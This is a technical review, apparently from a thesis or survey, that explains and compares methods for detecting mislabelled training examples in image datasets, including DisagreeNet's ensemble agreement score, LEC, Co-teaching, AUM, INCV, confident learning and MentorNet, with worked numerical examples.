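0.8 × 72x⁷(1 − x) = 0.2 × 252x²(1 − x)⁶,

which gives x = 0.49. An example with this score is equally likely to be clean or mislabelled. Below it lie about 90% of the mislabelled examples and 1.8% of the clean ones, so DisagreeNet would flag about 1,807 wrong labels and 142 right ones. The estimated noise rate would be 19.5%.

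The crossing point depends on the noise rate. With the same two curves but only 2% of the labels wrong, it drops to 0.37, and 29% of the mislabelled examples lie above it. A low noise rate also makes the lower curve harder to fit, because few examples belong to it. If the training set contains no errors, a two-part mixture will still usually find two groups, such as easy and hard photographs, and DisagreeNet will flag the hard ones because it does not test whether the lower group consists of errors.

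Shwartz describes the method as adding almost no hyperparameters, which are settings the user must choose. That is true of the cut-off, but how the ensemble members train also affects the scores, and therefore which labels the method flags. On CIFAR-100 with 20% symmetric noise, F1 fell from 0.90 to 0.83 when the networks trained without the usual random flips and crops of the photographs.

### What the ensemble adds

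Despite the name DisagreeNet, ELP doesn't measure how much the members differ. Suppose that all five members learn one label at epoch 7, and that they learn another at epochs 5, 6, 7, 8 and 9. The shares of members that match the label at each epoch are quite different:

| Learning times | Epochs 1–4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | ELP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7, 7, 7, 7, 7 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.40 |
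| 5, 6, 7, 8, 9 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 1 | 1 | 0.40 |

Both labels have the same average learning time, and therefore the same ELP. Shwartz writes that the score captures both the time of learning and its consistency across models, since it is lower if some members learn the label later than others. But this drop comes only from those members being late, and it disappears if others are early by the same amount.

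The scatter explains why an ensemble is useful. Suppose one network learns a right label at epoch 3 and happens to memorise a wrong one unusually early, at the same epoch. Its record can't separate the two. The other four members also learn the right label at epoch 3, but they learn the wrong one at epochs 6, 8, 5 and 9. Using all five members corrects for the first network's accident, giving an ELP of 0.80 for the right label and 0.48 for the wrong one.

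Averaging the learning time over N independent networks divides its standard deviation by √N. For example, networks might learn a mislabelled example at epoch 7 on average, with a standard deviation of 2.5 epochs, while the detector flags labels learned after epoch 4.5. If the learning times follow a normal distribution, a single network would miss this error 16% of the time, the average of five networks about 1.3% of the time, and the average of ten less than 0.1%. Clean examples benefit less because their learning times barely differ between networks.

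Averaging can't help if the whole ensemble tends to learn a wrong label early, as is likely for errors that follow a pattern. Nor can it help with hard clean examples, which all members learn late. In both cases, adding members only reinforces the wrong answer. In Shwartz's tests, extra networks helped most under asymmetric noise or at low noise rates. They made little difference under heavier symmetric noise, where the learning time of one network already separated the examples well.

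A detector could also use the spread directly, for instance by adding the standard deviation of the learning times as a second score. In the example with two ELPs of 0.40, such a detector would treat the label with scattered learning times as more suspect. Shwartz did not test such a score, and the two alternatives in the thesis also average over members and epochs, so the experiments don't show whether the spread adds useful information to the average.

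### The theorem on overfitting

Shwartz and colleagues support the method with a theorem about linear regression, which predicts a number from a weighted sum of the inputs. It is simple enough to analyse, unlike a deep network. The members start from random weights and improve them by gradient descent, a procedure that repeatedly changes the weights by a small step in the direction that reduces the training error. Disagreement here means the variance of the members' errors on test points, averaged over those points. The theorem assumes that

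- all members train on the same examples, whose inputs vary in every direction, so that there is one best set of weights;
- the steps are small, and the members have already taken many of them;
- there are many members, with starting weights that average zero;
- at the step in question, all members overfit, which here means that their test error rises.

It concludes that disagreement among the members increases at that step.

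This would be a reason to look at agreement. Networks overfit when they memorise wrong labels, so if overfitting made the members diverge, falling agreement could reveal the memorisation. Even then, the theorem would not prove that DisagreeNet works, because it concerns numerical predictions on test points, while ELP depends on when networks learn the labels of training examples. The theorem also covers all the members and test points together, so it cannot be used to identify which training labels are wrong.

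The theorem is also false as stated. In each step, a member with weights w moves to

w(I − μΣ) + μyXᵀ,

where X contains the training inputs, y the training labels, Σ is XXᵀ, I is the identity matrix and μ is the size of the step. The labels appear only in the last term, which is the same for all members. When one member's weights are subtracted from another's, that term cancels. The difference between them is multiplied by I − μΣ at each step, whatever the labels are, and under the theorem's own assumptions this makes it shrink. Changing the training labels can decide whether the members overfit, but it has no effect on how much they disagree.

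One weight is enough for a counterexample. Let the training set be a single input of 1 with the wrong label 1, and let the test point be the same input with the correct value 0.5. With μ = 0.1, each step moves a member's prediction a tenth of the way towards 1. Take two members that start at −0.2 and 0.2:

| Steps | Predictions | Test errors | Difference between members |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.58 and 0.72 | 0.08 and 0.22 | 0.14 |
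| 20 | 0.85 and 0.90 | 0.35 and 0.40 | 0.05 |
| 30 | 0.95 and 0.97 | 0.45 and 0.47 | 0.02 |

Both members overfit more and more, yet they move closer together. Adding more members with starting weights between these two changes nothing.

The mistake in the proof is an approximation. The proof writes the change in disagreement as the difference between two terms and drops one because the members' average gradient is close to zero after many steps. But the gradients in the term it keeps are also close to zero by then. In the example, the two terms are almost equal, and their difference is a fall in disagreement. *United We Stand* (Stern, Shwartz and Weinshall, 2023), a follow-up by the same group, repeats the theorem with the same proof.

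None of this affects the experiments. Deep networks are not linear, and the members of an ensemble can end up with very different weights after training on the same data, so they may well diverge when they memorise wrong labels. The only evidence that they do is the measured learning times.

### Why a yes-or-no record may beat loss or margin

ELP discards a lot of information, because a network that gives the label a probability of 51% counts the same as one that gives it 99%. Shwartz therefore tried two finer scores, the average cross-entropy loss and the average margin over all members and epochs. The average margin extends AUM from one network to an ensemble. All three scores worked well under symmetric noise, where loss or margin sometimes flagged mislabelled examples better than ELP, but ELP was clearly better under asymmetric noise.

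Shwartz's explanation is that networks give a wrong label some probability long before they predict it. Loss and margin reflect this partial learning, while a yes-or-no record does not. In the earlier training set, 40% of the birds are labelled "dog" and the network gives every bird 60% "bird" and 40% "dog". While this lasts, the given label has a probability of 0.6 for a clean example and 0.4 for a mislabelled one, a gap of 0.2. The yes-or-no record is 1 for the clean example and 0 for the mislabelled one, so the gap is five times as wide.

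The same rounding can also magnify a mistake. If a member gives a photograph of a bird a 45% probability of being a bird and 55% of being a dog, rounding records 0 for the correct label and 1 for the wrong one. Averaging over members and epochs reduces this effect when the probabilities vary around one half, but not if every member makes the same slight mistake throughout training.

To check the explanation, Shwartz selected clean and mislabelled examples that some network in the ensemble had learned at about the same time. For each group, the thesis tracks the share of networks that matched the label and the average probability they gave it. Under asymmetric noise, the share of matching networks separated the two groups more strongly than the average probability did for most of training. The average probability did better only for labels learned near the end, which were few. Under symmetric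 noise, the advantage of using the share was much smaller. These results fit the explanation, but they don't isolate why agreement separates the groups better.

Part of the advantage may come from the cut-off. On CIFAR-100 with 20% asymmetric noise, the ELP scores still had two peaks, while the peaks for loss and margin had merged into one. A mixture of two curves has trouble splitting a single peak, so it may place the cut-off badly even if the examples are ranked well. Loss and margin also have to be rescaled to between 0 and 1 before fitting a beta mixture. Because F1 depends on both the ranking and the cut-off, comparing the rankings alone would show how much of the difference is due to the score.

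### Keeping only what every member accepts

Learning with Ensemble Consensus, or LEC, uses differences among members more directly. Lee and Chung (2019), in *Robust Training with Ensemble Consensus*, start from the common practice of treating examples with a small loss as clean. Some wrong labels also have small losses, especially when there are many of them. Lee and Chung expected that a small change to the network would raise the loss on a memorised label, but not on a label that the network had learned from a general pattern. LEC works as follows:

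1. Train on all the examples for a warm-up period, ten epochs in most of the experiments.
2. Have each of M versions of the network rank the examples by loss, and let each version select those with the smallest losses. With a noise rate of 20%, it selects 80%.
3. Train only on the examples that all M versions selected.
4. Repeat the selection throughout the rest of training.

The versions can be separate networks, repeated passes through one network with some random parts switched off, or the same network at successive epochs. With five versions of each kind, the final accuracy on the CIFAR-10 test set was:

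| Source of the versions | 60% symmetric noise | 40% asymmetric noise |
|---|---|---|
| One network, no ensemble | 74.0% | 78.8% |
| Random passes through one network | 76.7% | 80.7% |
| Separate networks | 79.6% | 84.0% |
| Successive epochs of one network | 80.4% | 86.4% |

The best variant also takes little compute. It trains a single network and records which examples had small losses in the preceding epochs. Lee and Chung chose it because networks forget unusual examples more easily than typical ones, so a label that the network has only memorised is less likely to keep a small loss for several epochs in a row.

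LEC discards an example if even one member rejects its label, which is the reverse of a consensus filter's rule. If five independent members each wrongly rejected 20% of the clean labels and wrongly accepted 20% of the wrong ones, LEC would keep only 0.03% of the mislabelled examples, but also only 33% of the clean ones. In practice it keeps many more clean examples because members tend to accept the same ones. It still discards more of them as the number of members grows. Under 60% symmetric noise, accuracy was 80.4% with the last five epochs, but requiring a small loss in all the preceding epochs reduced it to 71.6%, which is worse than using no ensemble.

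Unlike ELP, this rule is sensitive to the spread of learning times. In the earlier example, the five members learned one label at epochs 7, 7, 7, 7, 7 and the other at epochs 5, 6, 7, 8, 9. Assuming a member's loss on a label is small once it has learned that label, all five members would have a small loss on the first label at epoch 8, but only four would on the second, so LEC would train on the first and leave out the second. This comparison is rough because LEC's own selection affects what the members learn next.

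LEC also needs the noise rate in advance, whereas DisagreeNet estimates it. Lee and Chung tested values that were a tenth too low or too high. With 60% symmetric noise, accuracy fell from 80.4% to 78.0% with the low value and to 79.3% with the high one. In the other three noise settings, the high value slightly improved accuracy. A user with no reliable estimate could be off by more than a tenth, and can't work out the noise rate from the number of examples LEC discards. Each version discards a share equal to the assumed rate, so together they always discard at least that much. The selection also changes during training, so the user gets a trained network but no definite list of errors.

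Lee and Chung tested one kind of noise that should be hard for any ensemble. They took the images on which networks trained on clean data differed most and gave each one its most plausible wrong label. On CIFAR-10 with 40% of the labels changed this way, the single-network variant of LEC reached 75.5%, while Co-teaching, in which two networks select small-loss examples for each other, reached 76.6%. LEC had led by almost seven percentage points under 40% asymmetric noise. Lee and Chung attribute the poor result to correlation among the errors, which makes them harder for members to expose by disagreeing. ELP should have the same difficulty if its members learn such labels early.

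### The cost of training several networks

Shwartz's main detection experiments used ten networks. Training a final classifier on the remaining examples brings the total to eleven training runs instead of one. The ten networks don't depend on each other, so they can be trained in parallel, but the total computation stays the same.

Calculating the scores adds almost no computation to training. A network already has to make a prediction for each training example to calculate the loss, and DisagreeNet only compares that prediction with the label. It needs to store one running count per example and can discard the networks afterwards. Because the network changes during each epoch, the predictions recorded in one epoch come from slightly different versions of it. The predictions are also made on randomly flipped or cropped versions of the photographs. Running every example through the network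 again at the end of each epoch would avoid both effects but require more computation.

In the 2023 follow-up, Stern and colleagues use the same count to classify new examples, with a method called max agreement prediction (MAP). For each possible class, MAP calculates the share of member-and-epoch pairs that predict it, then chooses the class with the largest share. ELP is the same share, calculated for a training example's given label. MAP leaves the wrong labels in the training set and relies on predictions from earlier epochs to outnumber those from later epochs, when the networks have memorised the errors.

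With five networks and 200 epochs, MAP reached 90.0% accuracy on CIFAR-10 with 40% symmetric noise. A single network at the end of training reached 67.7%, and a majority vote of the five final networks reached 78.5%. Adding networks to the majority vote until it stopped improving raised its accuracy only to 84.2%. In this test, using the record of earlier epochs improved accuracy more than adding networks did. On CIFAR-100 with 20% symmetric noise, the enlarged majority vote scored slightly higher than MAP with five networks, at 77.3% against 76.6%.

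Stern and colleagues also found that a few networks and a few evenly spaced epochs gave almost the same accuracy as the full record. This helps MAP because it has to store a copy of each network for every epoch it uses and run all the copies on each new example. For DisagreeNet, skipping epochs would save very little, since recording them takes almost no extra computation. Reducing its computation much would require training fewer networks or training them for less time. The MAP results suggest that fewer networks might be enough, but they measure accuracy on new examples rather than success at finding wrong labels in the training set.

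## How the rival detectors work: loss, margin, cross-validation and learned weights

DisagreeNet records whether each of several networks predicts the given label. Most of its rivals train only one or two networks and record a more detailed measure, such as the loss or the margin. They also differ in how they use that measure to decide which examples are mislabelled, and even a detector with a good score can fail if its cut-off is badly placed.

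### Small losses in Co-teaching

Every training run computes the loss of each example anyway, so the cheapest detector simply treats examples with a small loss as clean. Han, Yao and colleagues (2018), in *Co-teaching*, apply this small-loss rule with two networks of the same design that start from different random weights. Networks train on one small batch of examples at a time, 128 in this case. For each batch:

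1. Both networks compute the loss of every example.
2. Each network selects the share R of the batch on which its own loss is smallest.
3. Each network trains on the examples that the other one selected.

The share R depends on the epoch T:

R(T) = 1 − τ × min(T/10, 1)

Here τ is the share of each batch that the networks eventually discard, and Han and colleagues set it to the true noise rate. At a noise rate of 20%, the networks keep 90% of each batch at epoch 5 and 80%, or about 102 examples, from epoch 10 onwards. They can train on nearly everything at first because they don't memorise wrong labels that early, but the discarded share has to reach τ before they start memorising them.

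The networks exchange selections because a network that trains on its own selection reinforces its own mistakes. Once it selects an example with a wrong label, training on that example lowers its loss, which makes the network more likely to select it again. With an exchange, the example goes to a different network, which may still have a large loss on it. This argument is plausible, but Han and colleagues offer no proof. The exchange isn't guaranteed to help, because two networks that train on the same wrong labels can easily make the same mistakes, as the voting filters did.

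An earlier method, Decoupling, also trains two networks but uses only the examples on which their predictions differ. When Han and colleagues tried it on handwritten digits, the examples it selected were no cleaner than the training set as a whole. Two networks disagree on examples that are hard for some reason, and wrong labels are common among them.

Co-teaching needs the noise rate in advance, and it can select the wrong examples even when that rate is exact. In batches of 128 with a noise rate of 20%, the number of mislabelled examples averages about 26 but often falls as low as 21 or rises to 30. A rule that always discards 26 must therefore sometimes drop clean examples or keep mislabelled ones, even with a perfect ranking.

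Setting the discard rate to the true noise rate isn't best either. On the digits with 45% asymmetric noise, test accuracy was 87.6% when the networks discarded 45% of each batch, 97.9% when they discarded 56%, and 69.5% when they discarded 68%. Discarding more than the noise rate apparently hurts accuracy less than training on wrong labels, until too little data remains. A user who doesn't know the noise rate has no obvious way to find that point.

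Co-teaching produces a pair of trained networks. Its selection of examples changes from batch to batch, so anyone who wants a list of label errors has to rank the examples by their loss after training.

### Fitting two curves to the losses

Arazo, Ortego and colleagues (2019), in *Unsupervised Label Noise Modeling and Loss Correction*, avoid the need for a known noise rate by fitting a mixture of two curves to the losses, one for clean and one for mislabelled examples. DisagreeNet later fitted the same kind of beta mixture to ELP. The fitting works like this:

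1. Compute the cross-entropy loss of every training example and rescale the losses to between 0 and 1.
2. Start from a rough guess at the two beta curves and at the share of examples that belongs to each.
3. For each example, multiply the height of each curve at that loss by the curve's share. The high-loss curve's part of the total is the probability that the example is mislabelled.
4. Compute the mean m and variance s² of the losses for each curve, counting every example in proportion to its probability of belonging there. Then set a = m(m(1 − m)/s² − 1) and b = a(1 − m)/m. The curve's new share is the average of those probabilities.
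5. Repeat the last two steps until the curves settle, or at most ten times.

As an invented example, take a noise rate of 20%, clean losses with a mean of 0.1 and a variance of 0.01, and mislabelled losses with a mean of 0.5 and a variance of 0.02. The formulas give a = 0.8 and b = 7.2 for the clean curve, and 5.75 for both numbers of the other curve. The probabilities are then:

| Rescaled loss | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.5 |
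|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of being mislabelled | 5% | 33% | 72% | 91% |

The mixture gives the probability that an example is clean or mislabelled, so the user still has to choose a cut. In the invented example, flagging everything more likely mislabelled than clean puts the cut at a loss of about 0.34. *Is your noise correction noisy?* (2022) uses a stricter rule and treats an example as clean only if its probability of being clean exceeds 95%. This would lower the cut to about 0.2 and exclude many clean examples. That paper also fits Gaussian curves, which are symmetric and bell-shaped, instead of beta curves. Arazo and colleagues prefer beta curves because clean losses pile up close to zero, and a symmetric curve can't match that shape. The clean curve above is highest at zero because its a is below 1.

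Arazo and colleagues keep suspect examples in the training set. They refit the mixture after each epoch and use the probability, w, to blend the given label with the network's prediction. If a photograph has the label "dog", the network predicts "bird" and w is 0.9, the training target becomes 10% "dog" and 90% "bird". An earlier version of this blending used the same w for every example, which gave wrong labels too much influence and needlessly diluted the right ones. The new version depends on the network being right about the examples whose labels it overrides, which is difficult at high noise rates. With 80% of the labels randomised, Arazo and colleagues had to add a penalty to stop the network from assigning everything to one class.

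Loss-based detection depends on when one measures the losses. They are all high before the network has learned much and all low after it has memorised the labels, so at either stage they don't form two groups that a detector could separate. Arazo and colleagues had this problem with Clothing1M, a collection of clothing photographs with labels from the web. They started from a network pretrained on other images, and it fit many of the wrong labels within a single epoch of further training. They attribute this to the small training steps and to the structure of the errors, which are mostly mix-ups between similar-looking garments.

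### Averaging the margin over training

Pleiss and colleagues get around the problem of timing by averaging. AUM, the area under the margin, is an example's margin averaged over T epochs:

AUM = (M₁ + M₂ + … + M_T) / T

where M_t is the margin at epoch t. If the bird with the label "dog" has a margin of −2 for eight epochs and +3 for the last two, when the network has memorised the label, the AUM is (−16 + 6)/10 = −1. The final margin looks fine, but the average still gives the error away.

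Averaging also removes much of the fluctuation in the margins. In one CIFAR-10 run with 40% noise, the margins of a clean and a mislabelled photograph crossed several times during training, but their running averages stayed apart after the first few epochs.

On CIFAR-100 with 40% noise, up to 40% of the clean examples had a negative AUM, meaning that the network on average scored another class above the given label. A cutoff of zero would therefore wrongly flag these examples as mislabelled. The range of AUM values also differs between datasets, from about −4 to 2 on CIFAR-10 and from −7 to 5 on CIFAR-100, so each dataset needs its own cutoff.

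Pleiss and colleagues therefore add examples that are certain to be mislabelled and see what AUM those get. They call them threshold samples. The whole procedure is:

1. Pick N/(c + 1) examples at random, where N is the size of the training set and c the number of classes. Give them all the label of an extra, fake class.
2. Train a network on the altered training set and record the margin of every example at each epoch.
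3. Stop before the learning rate first drops, usually about halfway through normal training. The learning rate is the size of the steps in which the network changes, and smaller steps help it to memorise.
4. Find the 99th percentile of the threshold samples' AUM, the value that 99% of them don't exceed.
5. Flag every other example whose AUM is at or below that value.
6. Repeat the run with different threshold samples, in order to judge the examples that were in the fake class the first time.

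With 45,000 training images in ten classes, there are about 4,091 threshold samples, which leaves an average of 4,091 images in each real class, so the fake class is as common as the others. Its images have nothing in common except the label, so the network can learn them only by memorising each one, supposedly just as it does with wrong labels. Shuffling labels among the real classes would be less reliable, because some already mislabelled images would get their true label back by accident.

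Two runs of half the usual length take about as much computation as training one network normally. The method ranks the examples and flags suspect ones, without needing trusted labels or a known noise rate. The choice of the 99th percentile made little difference in the paper's tests, where using the 90th instead changed the final test error by only 4% of its value. The method depends much more on the assumption that a mislabelled example behaves like a threshold sample.

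### Why the cut falls too low under asymmetric noise

Pleiss and colleagues explain this failure with the earlier example, in which 40% of the birds are labelled "dog". One can quantify the failure when there are ten real classes.

First, one eleventh of the birds become threshold samples. Of all the birds, 54.5% are now labelled "bird", 36.4% "dog" and 9.1% the fake label. The network gives every bird roughly these probabilities before it memorises individual photographs.

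The margin is therefore still about +0.4 for a correctly labelled bird and −0.4 for a bird labelled "dog". For a threshold sample it is ln(9.1/54.5) = −1.8. Under symmetric noise at the same rate, each of the nine wrong labels gets only 4.0% of the birds, which changes the order:

| Margin of a photograph of a bird | Correct label | Wrong label | Fake label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% symmetric noise | +1.8 | −2.6 | −1.8 |
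| 40% asymmetric noise | +0.4 | −0.4 | −1.8 |

Under symmetric noise, mislabelled examples have lower margins than the threshold samples, so a cutoff near the top of the threshold samples' margins catches them. Under asymmetric noise, the mislabelled examples have much higher margins than the threshold samples. The network was trained on so many birds labelled "dog" that it scores "dog" well above the fake class for a bird. The cutoff therefore misses most of the mislabelled birds.

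In this calculation, a wrong label has a higher margin than a fake one whenever the noise rate exceeds 1/c, which is 10% for ten classes. In practice the method works at somewhat higher noise rates. Pleiss and colleagues found good recall at 20% asymmetric noise but problems at 30% and 40%. Margins vary between photographs, and the 99th percentile is well above the typical threshold sample, so a mislabelled photograph can have a higher margin than that sample and still be caught.

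Systematic errors harm the ranking less than the cutoff. Correct labels still have a higher margin than wrong ones, at +0.4 against −0.4, and in this idealised case a cutoff at zero would separate them perfectly. With real photographs, the two groups overlap much more than under symmetric noise because the gap between them is so small. Pleiss and colleagues suggest that threshold samples designed for this kind of noise might give a better cutoff, but designing them requires knowing the kind of noise. They also doubt that systematic errors often occur at such high rates.

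### Checking each half of the data with the other

INCV, short for iterative noisy cross-validation, goes back to the idea of the voting filters, that a classifier should not judge a label it has trained on. One round is very simple:

1. Split the training set at random into two halves.
2. Train a network on one half and predict the classes of the other half.
3. Keep the examples whose given label equals the prediction.
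4. Train a fresh network on the other half and check the first half in the same way.

This is Brodley and Friedl's filter with two folds and a single algorithm. Chen and colleagues add the theory behind the formulas given earlier for the fraction of kept examples that are clean. The theory also predicts that the network gives an unseen example its true class with probability 1 − ε, where ε is the noise rate, so one round keeps only that fraction of the clean examples and loses the rest.

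For 10,000 examples in ten classes with 40% symmetric noise, the formulas predict that one round keeps 3,600 clean examples and only 178 mislabelled ones, which is a small but excellent training set. The other 6,222 examples make a poor list of errors because 2,400 of them are clean. Flagging all 6,222 would find 96% of the wrong labels with a precision of 61%.

Results can be better than the theory predicts. A 110-layer network behaved much as predicted, but a 32-layer network trained for only 50 epochs kept a cleaner set, and a larger share of the clean examples, than predicted. The theory assumes that a network fits its half of the data completely, but the smaller network doesn't, which improves its results.

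INCV repeats the round to recover more of the clean examples. The first round produces a selected set, and the rejected examples become candidates for the next round. In each later round, the network trains on the selected set plus half of the candidates and checks the other half. Since the selected examples are mostly clean, the network makes fewer mistakes on the candidates than before.

Each round also removes the candidates with the highest losses, in proportion to the number of examples selected. The default ratio is ε/(1 − ε), the number of mislabelled examples per clean one, with ε estimated from how often the predictions match the labels in the first round. In the invented case, this removes about 2,519 of the 6,222 rejected examples. If all the removed examples were mislabelled, the noise rate among the remaining candidates would fall from 61% to 35%.

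Chen and colleagues ran four rounds of INCV on CIFAR-10. With 50% symmetric noise, the final selection contained about 90% of the clean examples, and about 10% of the selected labels were wrong. The share of clean examples recovered rose with each round, while the selection became slightly less clean. One reason may be that INCV never rechecks a selected example, so a wrong label that gets through in the first round stays in, and all later networks train on it.

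The last stage is a modified form of Co-teaching. Two new networks train only on the selected set for the first 40 or 80 of 200 epochs. After that, each batch combines 128 selected examples with up to 64 of the remaining candidates, and the networks exchange their small-loss selections as before. The number they keep starts at 128 and falls by the estimated noise rate of the selected set. If that rate is 10%, they keep about 115 of up to 192 examples. Ordinary Co-teaching needs the noise rate as an input, but here the first stage estimates it.

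INCV produces a selected set, some leftover candidates, an estimated noise rate and two trained networks. Chen and colleagues mainly wanted the networks. Anyone using INCV as a detector has to decide whether to count the leftover candidates as flagged, and precision and recall depend heavily on that decision.

### Class thresholds in confident learning

Confident learning also starts from out-of-sample predictions, but it uses the predicted class probabilities, not just the most likely class. *Confident Learning* (Northcutt, Jiang and Chuang, 2019) obtains these probabilities by four-fold cross-validation. The method works with any classifier that outputs probabilities because it does not change how the classifier is trained.

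A network may be much more confident about some classes than others, so each class gets its own threshold. The threshold for "bird" is the average probability the network gives to "bird" across all examples labelled "bird". An example counts as a likely member of a class if its probability for that class reaches the threshold. If it qualifies for several classes, the method picks the most probable of them, and if it qualifies for none, the method leaves it out of the count.

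Suppose that the thresholds are 0.9 for "bird", 0.4 for "dog" and 0.7 for "cat". Two photographs show how the result can differ from one round of INCV:

| Given label | P(bird) | P(dog) | P(cat) | One INCV round | Confident learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| bird | 0.52 | 0.45 | 0.03 | keeps it | flags it as a dog |
| dog | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 | rejects it | leaves it uncounted |

For the photograph labelled "bird", the network's probability of 0.52 for "bird" is low for that class, while its 0.45 for "dog" is high for that one. For the other photograph, the network gives "bird" the highest probability, but that probability is too low to count.

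Northcutt and colleagues include a simpler variant, which they describe as similar to a single round of INCV. It flags every example whose most likely class differs from its label. Apart from the number of folds, the main difference is the class thresholds. These matter most when some classes are rare or the network is overconfident about a few of them, because the simpler variant would then assign too many examples to those classes.

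The counts go into a table called the confident joint, with a row for each given label and a column for each likely true class. Cells on the diagonal count apparently correct labels, and the others count apparent errors. Because the method leaves some examples out, it scales up each row so that it adds up to the number of examples with that label. If 1,000 examples have the label "bird" and the row contains 720 likely birds and 80 likely dogs, the scaled row has 900 and 100. Dividing every cell by the total number of examples gives an estimate of how often each combination of label and true class occurs. The cells off the diagonal then add up to the estimated noise rate.

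There are several ways to get from this table to a list of flags:

- Flag the examples counted off the diagonal, which are the 80 likely dogs in this case.
- For each given label, flag as many examples as the scaled row suggests, starting with those that give the label the lowest probability. Here that is 100 of the supposed birds.
- For each pair of classes, flag the estimated number of errors, starting with the largest gap between the two probabilities.
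- Flag only the examples on which both of the last two rules agree.

Northcutt and colleagues use the direct count by default. After deleting the flagged examples, they give more weight in training to the classes that lost more of their members. If there should be 1,000 birds but only 800 correctly labelled ones remain, each counts 1.25 times.

The method assumes that the chance of a wrong label depends only on a photograph's true class. Under that assumption, Northcutt and colleagues prove that the count finds every error exactly, even when the predicted probabilities are imperfect. The proof requires each label to be more common in its own class than in any other. It also requires each predicted probability to fall on the same side of its class threshold as an ideal model's would, and no example to qualify for two classes.

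These conditions are demanding. The theory's ideal model gives every photograph of a bird the same probabilities, which are the rates at which birds get each label. Real networks are much less sure about a distant bird in fog than about a sparrow on a branch. If that uncertainty raises the probability of another class above its threshold, confident learning flags a correct label. The theorem assumes this doesn't happen, so it doesn't help with the hardest part of the job, which is telling mislabelled examples from difficult ones with correct labels.

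### Mentor and student networks

*MentorNet* (Jiang, Zhou and colleagues, 2018) trains a second network to learn from known cases what a wrong label looks like, which none of the methods so far does. This mentor network gives each example in the current batch a weight between 0 and 1. The student network is the ordinary image classifier. Training multiplies the student's loss on each example by that example's weight, so an example with a weight of 0.5 has half the usual influence and one with a weight of 0 has none.

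The mentor doesn't receive the photographs. Its inputs are:

- the student's current loss on the example;
- the difference between that loss and a running average of a chosen percentile of the batch losses;
- the given label;
- the percentage of training completed.

The percentile makes the loss relative, since a loss of 1 is low at the start of training but may be high near the end. The mentor can also use the losses from the last few epochs, although on the CIFAR datasets it used only the current loss.

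There are two ways to train a mentor. The first needs no trusted labels, because the mentor learns to imitate a fixed rule. Jiang and colleagues use a rule with two settings, λ₁ and λ₂. An example gets full weight if its loss is at most λ₁, no weight if its loss is at least λ₁ + λ₂, and a proportional weight in between. With λ₁ = 1 and λ₂ = 2, the bird labelled "dog" from the earlier table would get a weight of 0.42 early in training, when its loss is 2.17. It would get full weight later, when the network has memorised the label and the loss is 0.07. The low early weight is meant to prevent this memorisation. If λ₂ is zero, the rule gives low-loss examples full weight and ignores the rest.

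The other way is to learn from examples with known errors. Jiang and colleagues took 5,000 CIFAR-10 images for which they had the true labels. They trained the mentor to output 1 if an image's given label was right and 0 if it was wrong, based on the student's losses at that stage, and retrained it twice during the student's training. For the first fifth of training, when the losses aren't yet informative, the mentor dropped examples at random. The mentor trained on CIFAR-10 also worked for a student learning CIFAR-100, which has different classes and ten times as many. That suggests it had learned something fairly general about losses.

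Weights that fall as the loss rises also limit how much any one example can affect training. Jiang and colleagues show that training with such weights amounts to minimising a flattened version of the loss. With the settings above, the flattened loss equals the ordinary one up to 1, then rises more and more slowly until it reaches 2, where it stays, whereas ordinary cross-entropy loss has no upper limit. The flattening protects against wrong labels, but a hard clean example also stops affecting training if its loss gets too high.

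Jiang and colleagues use the weights to train a better student and do not flag any examples as mislabelled. One could flag examples with a low weight at a chosen epoch, but this would be a new detector with its own cut-off to justify.

In comparisons, "MentorNet" can also refer to quite different methods. Han and colleagues tested the version with a fixed small-loss rule, which is essentially one network selecting its own training examples. Another version uses a mentor trained on 5,000 trusted labels, information that most other methods lack, so results for one version are weak evidence of how well the other works.

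### Learning from whole training curves

Jia, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Learning from Training Dynamics*, also train a network on known errors, but they create the errors themselves, and their network is a detector from the start. It works in three stages:

1. Take a dataset whose labels are almost all correct, change some of them at random and note which ones.
2. Train an image classifier on the result. For each example, record the probability of the given label at every epoch, which gives a curve. Train a second network to tell the curves of changed labels from those of unchanged ones.
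3. Train an image classifier on the dataset to be checked, record the same kind of curves and run them through the second network. Its output is the probability that each label is wrong.

The second network is a small LSTM, a type of network for sequences, with two layers of 64 units. Its only input is the probability of the given label, so the number of classes doesn't matter. A detector trained on CIFAR-100 can be used unchanged on photographs of 200 bird species or on clothing, although further training on artificial errors in the new dataset improved it.

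AUM and ELP use a fixed rule that weights every epoch equally, whereas the LSTM can learn which parts of the curve matter. For three mislabelled CIFAR-10 images, Jia and colleagues estimated how much each epoch contributed to the LSTM's output. The first half of training mattered most, which is consistent with stopping AUM before the learning rate drops. But the second half also contributed, perhaps because the probabilities of wrong labels fluctuate more there, and a plain average can't use those fluctuations.

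The source dataset can contain some unknown label errors. To test this, Jia and colleagues corrupted CIFAR-10's labels twice and labelled only the second round as errors when training the detector, so it learned to treat the first round as clean. The detector still worked well on another dataset as long as the first-round errors made up no more than about 20% of the labels.

A more serious problem is that artificial errors may not produce the same curves as real ones. A detector trained on random errors may miss errors that follow a pattern, because networks tend to learn those early. The curves also depend on the length of training and the learning rate, so the user should probably keep both close to the original settings.

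### Three choices behind a score

Pickler and colleagues break a detector's score down into three choices, and several well-known methods differ in only one or two of them.

A detector can score examples that the model has trained on (in-sample) or examples held out from training (out-of-sample). In-sample scoring needs only one training run, but the model may memorise the wrong labels. Out-of-sample scoring requires cross-validation. The timing also differs slightly, since in-sample scores are computed during an epoch, while the network is still changing, and out-of-sample scores are computed at the end of it.

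Another choice is how to measure the mismatch between the prediction and the given label. The options include the cross-entropy loss, the margin with its sign reversed, and a score that is 1 if the predicted class differs from the label and 0 otherwise.

The remaining choice is how to combine the epochs. A detector can use only the last epoch, average the mismatch over all epochs, or average the predicted probabilities and then measure the mismatch once. The last two methods can give different results. Suppose the model gives one example's label a probability of 0.5 at both of two epochs, and another's 0.9 and then 0.1. The average probability is 0.5 for both, so a loss computed from it is also the same for both. The average of the two losses is 0.69 for the first example and 1.20 for the second, because the loss rises steeply as the probability approaches zero.

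| Method | Has the model trained on the example? | Mismatch with the label | Epochs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Co-teaching | Yes | Cross-entropy loss | Last one only |
| AUM | Yes | Reversed margin | Average |
| ELP with one network | Yes | 1 if the prediction differs from the label, otherwise 0 | Average |

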